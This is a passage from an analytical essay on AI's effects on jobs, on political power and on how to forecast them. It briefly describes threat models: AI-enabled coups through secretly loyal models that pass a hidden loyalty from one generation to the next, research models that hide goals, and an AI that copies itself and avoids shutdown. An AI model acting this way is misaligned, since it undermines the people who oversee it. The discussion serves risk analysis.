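Acemoglu and Korinek disagree mainly about inputs, since the productivity formula above follows Acemoglu's approach. The modest scenario's inputs give 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.72%, which is almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, although the scenario reaches it by 2030. The extreme scenario's inputs give a result twenty times as large, mostly because the share of work that involves AI is 7.5 times as high. The gain from each use of AI is only about 2.7 times as high.

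The share of work that uses AI depends on what AI can do and how much people use it, which differ by similar factors (2.5 and 3). Recent progress makes it hard to defend a low limit on what AI can do. Slow adoption is a more plausible reason to expect small effects by 2030, but it becomes less plausible over longer periods. Most 2023 forecasts from banks and consultancies were close to the substantial scenario, which assumes that AI is used for 12% of all work.

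### Have office jobs begun to disappear?

Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted so far. This fits both the modest scenario and the early stage of the extreme one, because the three scenarios differ little before the end of 2027. Data on particular occupations and age groups might show a change sooner than national totals.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US, finds an unusual shortfall in US white-collar jobs. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report counts about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly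 held back on hiring rather than laying people off.

The size of the gap depends on assuming that the earlier trend would have continued. Its timing is also evidence against AI being the main cause. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates job losses in the main white-collar sectors from late 2022, when OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT and few firms could have reorganised around it. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom better explain the start of the decline. The more time passes after the boom, though, the less it can explain any further decline.

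RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. It began with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). This interest doesn't make the job counts wrong, and the report says that AI may not explain the whole gap.

Comparing workers within the same firm gives better evidence about causes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than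 assists people, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home.

Higher interest rates would normally affect a firm's junior accountants and junior warehouse staff together, so this comparison removes much, but not all, of the effect of interest rates. For example, firms that hired too many young programmers during the pandemic might have cut back on programmers in particular. Still, the combination of results is hard to explain without AI.

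Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on actual use of Claude. Real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. An average across all ages could hide job losses among the young. The wage results are harder to reconcile with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employers adjusted mainly through jobs rather than pay. The effect on wages was largest among the lowest earners, and there was none among the highest. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the apparent effect of AI may be an ordinary slowdown.

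The losses among young workers fit the early part of Vinge's forecast, in which automation starts with simpler jobs and moves on to more skilled ones. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of vacancies was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Across the whole economy, that share hardly changed. If employers stop training juniors, they may run short of experienced staff in ten years. They might then start hiring juniors again, or they might automate the senior jobs too, which is the only one of the two responses that would lead to the shrinking elite Vinge forecast.

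### Call centres

Call centres should show the effects of AI early, because chatbots can already do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the eight most recent show employment lower than a year earlier.

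In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office and administrative work until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then it has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has kept growing, so general economic weakness doesn't explain the change well. AI could explain it, but companies might also have moved customers to websites and apps that don't use AI. A fall of about 5% in nearly three years is far from the collapse that some people expected.

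The Philippines is a partial exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. The industry includes IT and other business services, so call centres could be shrinking even as the industry as a whole grows. AI may also help Filipino workers win business from abroad. Fortune (2026) cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that something similar may be happening with labour, since lower language barriers make it easier for work to move between countries. If so, employment could grow in the Philippines even while it fell worldwide.

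In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, software or data roles, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI, so some of these workers may have to move again.

*Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), forecasts similar difficulties on a larger scale for the United States. It suggests that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but about 11 million people might still have to leave declining occupations. Only about one in seven could move into growing work with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two fifths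 of the job market. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out much of this hardship, because in it a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full average wage.

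## How is power among people expected to shift?

Workers replaced by machines lose some bargaining power as well as their wages. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Governments, likewise, have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Many forecasts of how AI will change politics start from the possibility that this need will end. Drexler suggested that governments might no longer need citizens, but he was writing about nanotechnology rather than AI, and Vinge mentioned the idea only in a parenthesis. More recent writers have worked out how this might happen.

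### What governments need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that citizens supply to governments. They pay taxes, so a government that wants more revenue has a reason to educate them and let them prosper. They staff the army and the police, which can overthrow a government or refuse to fire on a crowd. They also use their own judgement to write, interpret and enforce the laws. The paper argues that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped to bring about democracy two generations later.

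AI could replace people in all three roles and make the state stronger at the same time. A government with good enough surveillance might predict a protest and stop it before it grew.

Citizens probably wouldn't lose all this leverage at once. AI already does some office work, but no robot can yet police a city. Income tax revenue might also hold up for a while, since workers' total income stays about level even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. A government could therefore still depend on human soldiers, and on taxes from wages, years after many voters had lost their jobs.

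### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of society without a coup, a machine rebellion or any sudden jump in what AI can do. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
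3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against any limits.
6. If several systems drift in this way together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

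People could lose power to AI systems without anyone wanting that outcome. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government may automate its army because it fears a neighbour that has already done so. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of this outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may live better than they do now but have little say in what the economy is used for. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing while their influence on the surrounding states remains small. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford even necessities.

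The third claim is the most doubtful. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. People can evidently keep explicit influence after they stop being economically useful. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and every government so far has depended on at least some of its people. Kulveit and colleagues admit that implicit influence is hard to assess because we have never seen a society without it.

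In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people who lose their jobs or their autonomy will interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

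Kulveit and colleagues expect that security forces equipped with AI could make revolt ineffective. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since resistance is more likely to succeed while the state and employers still need people. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, won contractual limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when the studios couldn't make films without them. Nineteenth-century machine-breakers are a less encouraging example, since Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

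### Do oil states show what would happen?

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares economies run on AI to rentier states, whose governments live on income from resources such as oil more than on what their people produce. These governments may come closest to being able to do without their citizens. An oil-rich ruler gains little revenue from better schools, so he has less reason to build them. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies will earn their money from machines, and they too will have less reason to invest in people.

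Research on oil and democracy gives this some support. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. He found some evidence for three explanations: rulers use oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, they spend it on repression, and oil-based growth doesn't bring the changes in education and work that usually lead people to demand democracy.

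Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparisons between countries can mislead, because a monarchy in the Persian Gulf might have stayed autocratic without oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced oil, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to lead to dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

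If Andersen and Ross are right, a valuable resource harms democracy mainly when the government collects the income. AI profits currently go to private companies. All corporate taxes together supplied only about 12% of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so no large democracy is yet close to relying mainly on taxes from AI. But private ownership might not protect citizens, because the companies could become powerful enough to influence the government.

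Oil wealth also affects living conditions very differently from country to country. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Rulers enriched by AI may have less reason to do so, since automated security forces could remove that threat.

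Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and it now has a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti on oil discoveries found that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage most others suffered. This gives established democracies only some reassurance, because the Norwegian government still needed Norwegians to work and serve in the army.

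AI differs from oil in ways that could make its effects on citizens either better or worse.

| | Oil | AI | Likely effect on citizens' leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for people | Rulers still hire soldiers and officials | Machines might do these jobs too | Weaker than in an oil state |
| Supply | Wells run dry, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries | AI doesn't run out | Weaker |
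| Competition | An oilfield keeps most of its value without much innovation | Rivals keep offering better or cheaper models | Stronger, if lower prices pass the gains to customers |
| Control | Whoever holds the wells holds the income | People can copy some models, but data centres are easy to seize | Unclear |

The oil comparison therefore makes it plausible that governments would neglect people they don't need, but it doesn't show that they would have to. It is also better evidence about countries that are already autocratic than about long-established democracies.

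### Coups with hardly any accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a faster way for citizens to lose power. Someone who stages a coup today has to persuade some soldiers to take part and others to stay in their barracks. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, but even a few battalions contain hundreds of people who might refuse or talk. AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could reduce the number of accomplices to almost none, in three ways:

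- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the army deploys them before anyone has settled whether they should follow an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, until one of them is running military equipment.
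- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or hack into the state's own forces.

Forethought says that all of this requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025. The first two routes also require armies or governments to have put AI in important positions. Replacing soldiers would take capable robots as well as software. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1, but low cost wouldn't help someone seize power if the robots couldn't hold a building. The evidence for secret loyalty is more direct, because researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. This shows that the method is possible in a laboratory, but not that such a model could get through military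 testing.

The remedies proposed for these three routes are to make AI systems obey the law rather than a particular leader, have outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and have armies buy from several suppliers so that nobody controls enough machines for a coup. Some of these measures would do little about gradual disempowerment. Competition between AI companies makes a coup harder because no single company is far ahead, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition to push people out of the economy. A single, closely regulated AI project might slow that process, but it would also leave a would-be dictator with only one organisation to capture.

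### De Garis's war over superintelligence

Some forecasters expect people to fight over intelligent machines before the machines make anyone powerless. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, expected brain-like computers within one or two human generations and thought they would come to dominate world politics. He calls a vastly superhuman machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. A later paper, *The Artilect War*, divides humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, "Terrans", who want to prevent it, and "Cyborgs", who want to become artilects by adding components to their brains.

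In De Garis's forecast, household robots get noticeably cleverer every year, and people begin to ask whether there should be a limit. Political parties form around the question. Opponents assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. Finally the Terrans realise that they must strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose. They seize a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, but the Cosmists have prepared for this, and a world war follows late in the century.

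The logic of the first strike is the most plausible part of de Garis's argument. A side that believes it will soon be helpless has a reason to act early, and the other side has a reason to prepare. The forecast of billions of deaths is much weaker. De Garis extends a graph of war deaths that runs from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50–100 million in the Second. Taking 75 million for the Second World War, deaths doubled about every 21 years between 1815 and 1945. At that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill about nine billion people, which is more than are alive today. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as this trend implies.

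De Garis's evidence that humanity will divide evenly over whether to build artilects, or godlike machines, is also weak. He asked audiences at his talks whether people should build them despite the risk, and they usually split between 40/60 and 60/40. People who attend such talks are not a representative sample of humanity. De Garis also noticed that most of them, like him, were torn, and ambivalent people might compromise rather than go to war.

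Hugo de Garis predicts a war over whether to build artilects, machines far more intelligent than humans. In his forecast, Cyborgs, who enhance their own brains with machine parts, hope to avoid the war by letting everyone become an artilect. De Garis expects them to hasten it instead. Terrans, who oppose building artilects, would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and a machine, and would strike sooner once they saw Cyborgs in daily life. This division between enhanced and unenhanced people can't exist yet, since brain implants are still medical devices. A gap between people who can afford the best AI and people who can't could open much earlier, but it would be easier to close because no one would need surgery.

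### The politics of 2026

AI is now a prominent political issue in the United States, though not in the form de Garis expected. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats who won back control of Congress in November stress the need to regulate AI. President Trump favours rapid development and has mostly left safety to the companies, but has said he is open to more guardrails. The two existing parties differ over regulation, and neither exists to build or prevent superintelligence.

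The closest thing to a Terran demand is a lawsuit. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. They argue that the companies are breaking the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers, and they warn of a permanent loss of control over AI. The lawsuit is evidence that the opposition is serious, but also that the opponents still expect institutions to settle the matter.

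De Garis predicted that Cosmists would become more determined as opposition grew. Instead, the heads of several AI companies have called for slower development so that safety measures can catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. These leaders may have commercial reasons for saying this, and they are still building more capable models. But they don't fit either of de Garis's main camps, because they build AI while asking the government to restrain them.

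HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* describes an alleged petrol-bomb attack on OpenAI's chief executive in San Francisco by a suspect who carried an anti-AI manifesto. In Indianapolis, someone reportedly shot at a councilman's home after a vote on a data centre and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The HSToday article says it may be too early to speak of an organised movement. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI is nevertheless creating conditions that have historically preceded political violence, partly by reordering the labour market.

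These attacks resemble one of de Garis's stages, but they are weak evidence that the later stages will follow. For example, a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, but this did not start a war over health insurance. People angry about a data centre may also be more concerned about electricity bills and noise than about superintelligence.

The events fit Jedlička's milder forecast better. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by people expecting the technological singularity. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on the industry, facing an "AI-resistance movement" of people who have lost work or autonomy. Both groups could form even if superintelligence never arrived. But Jedlička allows for conflict, compromise and different results in different countries, so almost any political reaction to AI would fit his account.

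### Could AI spread power instead?

The opposite forecast is that cheap intelligence will help people who have little power now. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain an eviction notice, and a small newspaper can have AI agents read thousands of pages of government contracts. The landlord and the government have the same tools and can pay for more of them, but the first hour of legal help probably matters more than the thousandth, so the weaker side could still benefit more. Models that anyone can download would help keep a few companies from controlling these tools, although running millions of copies would still take a data centre.

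In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) accepts that AI might create abundance and unprecedented freedom. He focuses on the less likely outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Better advice for tenants would do little to protect them from that, because it wouldn't make employers or armies need them again.

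The best-known hopeful forecast about democracy, from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is that democracies could turn a lead in AI into a "durable advantage" over autocracies (quoted in Amadori et al.). The optimistic result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Amodei made this conditional on democracies working together to gain and keep the lead, and he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself.

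Power might not be widely spread even in a world led by democracies. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that won the race might not remain stable internally. Forethought adds that a coup in the leading country could give its organisers control over much of the rest of the world. The larger the lead that Amodei hopes for, the more power a successful coup would bring.

Amodei has since paid more attention to dangers inside democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he included AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and letting the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks,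 an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Strict rules could keep out smaller competitors, which would leave the government with fewer companies to watch and everyone with fewer alternatives.

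## How can a distant forecast be turned into early tests?

Many forecasts about friendship, work and power run to 2040 or beyond, so forecasting researchers look for earlier events that should happen if a forecast is on track. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the terms, so that people who disagree about the forecast at least agree about what it predicts.
2. Fix a resolution criterion, the rule that will decide whether the forecast came true.
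3. Split the forecast into a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before.
4. Look for indicators, which are events or measurements due before the forecast's date that rival views expect with different probabilities.
5. Write those probabilities down before anyone knows the result.

Skipping the last step ruins the rest, because almost anyone can explain afterwards why an event fits their view.

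### Definitions and resolution criteria

No observation could settle whether a government "no longer needs its citizens". In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned a related fear into a question that people can answer. They asked whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will do at least one of several things, including freezing assets that affect 1% of the population for over a year, keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, and restricting the movements of more than 3% of residents for three months.

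The thresholds are arbitrary, but people with opposite views of AI could read the same news in 2030 and agree on whether they had been met. However, a health ministry that used AI to enforce an ordinary quarantine might meet the condition about movement even though no AI system had gained power. The question writers looked for such false positives, and for false negatives. They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer nearly certain, since people learn little from a result they all expected.

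In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They had to define even the word "human", which includes anyone descended through live births from the people of 2022. If everyone chose to become a digital being, that would not count as a catastrophe. Without this exception, a peaceful version of Hanson's world of uploads could have counted as extinction.

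They also needed a rule for deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a chosen panel of researchers believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. Nobody could convene that panel after human extinction, but forecasts of less severe events also need a rule for causation. For example, a forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment should include a way to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession.

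### A chain of conditional steps

The stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish (a capability exists, people deploy it, society changes) make a natural chain. Suppose someone forecasts that a third of today's office jobs will have gone to machines by 2045, and breaks the forecast down like this:

| Step | Probability, if the previous step happens | Probability of the whole forecast once this step has happened |
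|---|---|---|
| Machines can do most office work | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Most large firms deploy them | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| A third of office jobs disappear | 0.5 | 1 |

The initial probability is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. If the machines arrive, it rises only to 0.30, because the forecaster already expected them and most of the doubt was about firms and jobs. If it became clear that the machines would not arrive in time, the forecast would fail.

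Forecasters have to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The overall probability of deployment here is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which already includes the doubt about capability. Someone who multiplied the overall probabilities of all three steps (0.8, 0.48 and 0.24) would get 0.09 instead of 0.24, because they would count the same doubts more than once.

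A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result, and almost any outcome looks unlikely once a forecaster divides it into enough steps. One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues noticed this in the debate about extinction. People who doubted the danger multiplied the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while people who feared it multiplied the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive, so each side got a low probability for the outcome it had divided up. Forecasters can guard against this by building both chains and checking that the two results add up to one.

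Some researchers object to single probabilities altogether. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. If you have seen three sides of a die and only one has a star, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. CSET suggests reporting both figures, calling the lower one "belief" and the higher one "plausibility".

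Ranges do something similar for a chain. If the three probabilities above range from 0.7 to 0.9, from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 0.3 to 0.7, the result could be anywhere from 8% to 50%. This range reflects the uncertainty better than 24% does, but it is less useful to someone choosing between two policies.

### Vinge's two lists

Vinge came closer to turning his forecast into early tests than most writers who shared his expectations. In his 1993 essay, he described symptoms of an approaching Singularity. He expected higher-level jobs to be automated and ideas to spread ever faster, until even the most radical quickly became commonplace.

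In 2007 Vinge described the opposite case, an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software for machine intelligence. Software engineers still have to create software, large projects collapse, and demand for better hardware falls. Data storage, which has a simple and regular structure, is among the last technologies to stop improving. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases, but lack the software to use them properly.

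| Symptom | Evidence by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Approaching Singularity (1993)** | | |
| Automation reaches higher-level jobs | AI does part of the work of programmers and analysts; employment of young people has fallen in the most exposed occupations, but experienced workers have held steady | Partly present |
| Ideas spread faster and radical ones become commonplace | Most US adults under 65 have used generative AI, but they use it for only a small share of their working hours | Partly present |
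| **Failed Singularity (2007)** | | |
| Software remains a job for engineers | AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and people without training make simple apps, but engineers still direct the serious work | Mostly absent |
| Large software projects collapse | Some still fail, as they did in 1993, but AI agents complete ever longer programming tasks | Mostly absent |
| Demand for better hardware falls | The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024 | Absent |
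| Huge databases lie unused for want of software | Companies train language models on vast collections of text | Mostly absent |

The chip figure comes from Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). The table mostly supports Vinge. He deserves credit for naming in advance what would count against him, but his lists are weaker tests than they look.

Vinge's symptoms have no thresholds for how many jobs machines must take or how senior those jobs must be, so scoring them is a matter of judgement. In 1993 Vinge pointed out that mathematics and design programs were already relieving people of routine work. A symptom that was present 33 years ago, and that any useful office software would produce, is weak evidence that a Singularity is near.

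The 2007 list also describes only one way for the Singularity to fail, which is that the software never works. If the software worked very well but hospitals, courts and schools took fifty years to reorganise around it, none of the 2007 symptoms would appear, yet society wouldn't change in the way Vinge expected. The absence of those symptoms is therefore strong evidence against people who thought machine intelligence would fail, but hardly any evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor.

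### How far should an indicator move us?

Vinge gave no probabilities for his symptoms, so nobody can calculate how much they support his forecast. With probabilities, the calculation is simple. Take a forecast with a 0.30 chance of being true, such as the one about office jobs once the machines exist. Suppose an indicator has a 0.8 chance of appearing if the forecast is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false.

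Among 1,000 such forecasts, about 300 would be true, and the indicator would appear for 240 of them. It would also appear for 280 of the 700 false ones. The forecast would therefore be true in 240 of the 520 cases where the indicator appears (46%), and in only 60 of the 480 cases where it does not (12.5%).

The likelihood ratio is a shortcut to the same answer. It is the probability of an observation if the forecast is true, divided by its probability if the forecast is false. Here it is 0.8/0.4 = 2 when the indicator appears and 0.2/0.6 = ⅓ when it doesn't. Multiplying the odds of the forecast, 0.30 to 0.70, by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

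| Chance of the indicator if the forecast is true | Chance if it is false | Forecast's probability if the indicator appears | Forecast's probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

A proponent could truthfully say of either indicator, "I gave this an 80% chance, and it happened." But the event in the bottom row gives the forecast almost no support, because people who reject the forecast expected it too. Better chatbots next year would be one such indicator.

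A test that could raise the probability of a forecast could also lower it. The informative indicator has a 52% chance of appearing, which would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.46, and a 48% chance of being absent, which would lower it to 0.125. The weighted average, 0.52 × 0.46 + 0.48 × 0.125, is still about 0.30, so nobody can expect a test to make them more confident on average. Anyone who is sure beforehand that the evidence will support their view should already have raised their probability.

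Several indicators together can be much stronger evidence than one. Two indicators that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a probability of 0.30 to 0.63 if they were independent, but often they aren't. For example, a fall in vacancies for junior accountants and a fall in the number employed are nearly the same event, so counting both in full would exaggerate the evidence.

Choosing indicators after the fact does more damage. Suppose the forecast is false and someone looks at twenty independent indicators of the informative kind. About eight will appear anyway. If that person writes about those eight and leaves out the other twelve, the calculated probability of the forecast will rise from 30% to 99%. With all twenty included, it falls close to zero. The symptoms in an essay about the Singularity may be the ones its author happened to notice, so a list published in advance, even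 one as loose as Vinge's, is more useful than a longer list compiled today.

### Finding informative questions

A conditional tree is a way to find good indicators by asking experts what would change their minds. Unlike the steps in the chain above, which must all happen, the events in a tree make the final outcome more or less likely but aren't required for it. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, vaccination halves a person's risk of infection, and exposure to the disease then multiplies it by 3.5. A 10% risk would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

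Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Every participant estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Participants then named events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the danger.

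To compare questions, the researchers calculated how much of a person's uncertainty about the final outcome each answer should remove on average. A question whose answer settled the outcome would score 100%. The informative indicator in the example above would score about 12%, and the uninformative one about 0.2%.

| Question | Where it came from | Uncertainty about extinction removed |
|---|---|---|
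| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems restrict many people's assets, votes or movements? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning earn? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Who wins Kurzweil's bet with Kapor on the Turing test? | Forecasting platform | 0.27% |
| Does anyone emulate a human brain? | Forecasting platform | 0.23% |

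McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The comparison slightly favours the method, because the platforms weren't trying to find questions that bear on extinction. It also depends on the judgement of eight people, who made some of their forecasts in a minute or less.

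Kurzweil's bet did badly as an indicator because the superforecasters saw little connection between a machine that talks like a person and human extinction. The same bet might be more informative for forecasts about AI companions. An indicator's usefulness depends on the forecast, so a list built for extinction can't simply be reused for forecasts about marriage or employment. The method could be reused, although interviews and question writing on this scale are expensive.

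The highest-scoring question also runs until 2050, so it gives a late warning. Events close to a catastrophe are more informative about it than distant ones, but they leave less time to act. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasters and paired each with the question about the fate of humanity. The series is due to end in July 2100.

### Did near-term events divide the camps?

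If people disagree about AI because they expect different things to happen soon, their views should converge over the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly researchers who work on AI safety or know the subject well. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

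The participants had to find events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone then made forecasts on the 33 most promising, spending up to ten minutes on each, and studied four questions for about an hour each.

The sceptics' median estimate of the danger went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. Researchers who take part in such exercises on other subjects seem somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

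The camps disagreed about some near-term events, but those disagreements explained little of the gap. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned group's estimate of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics' estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
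| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

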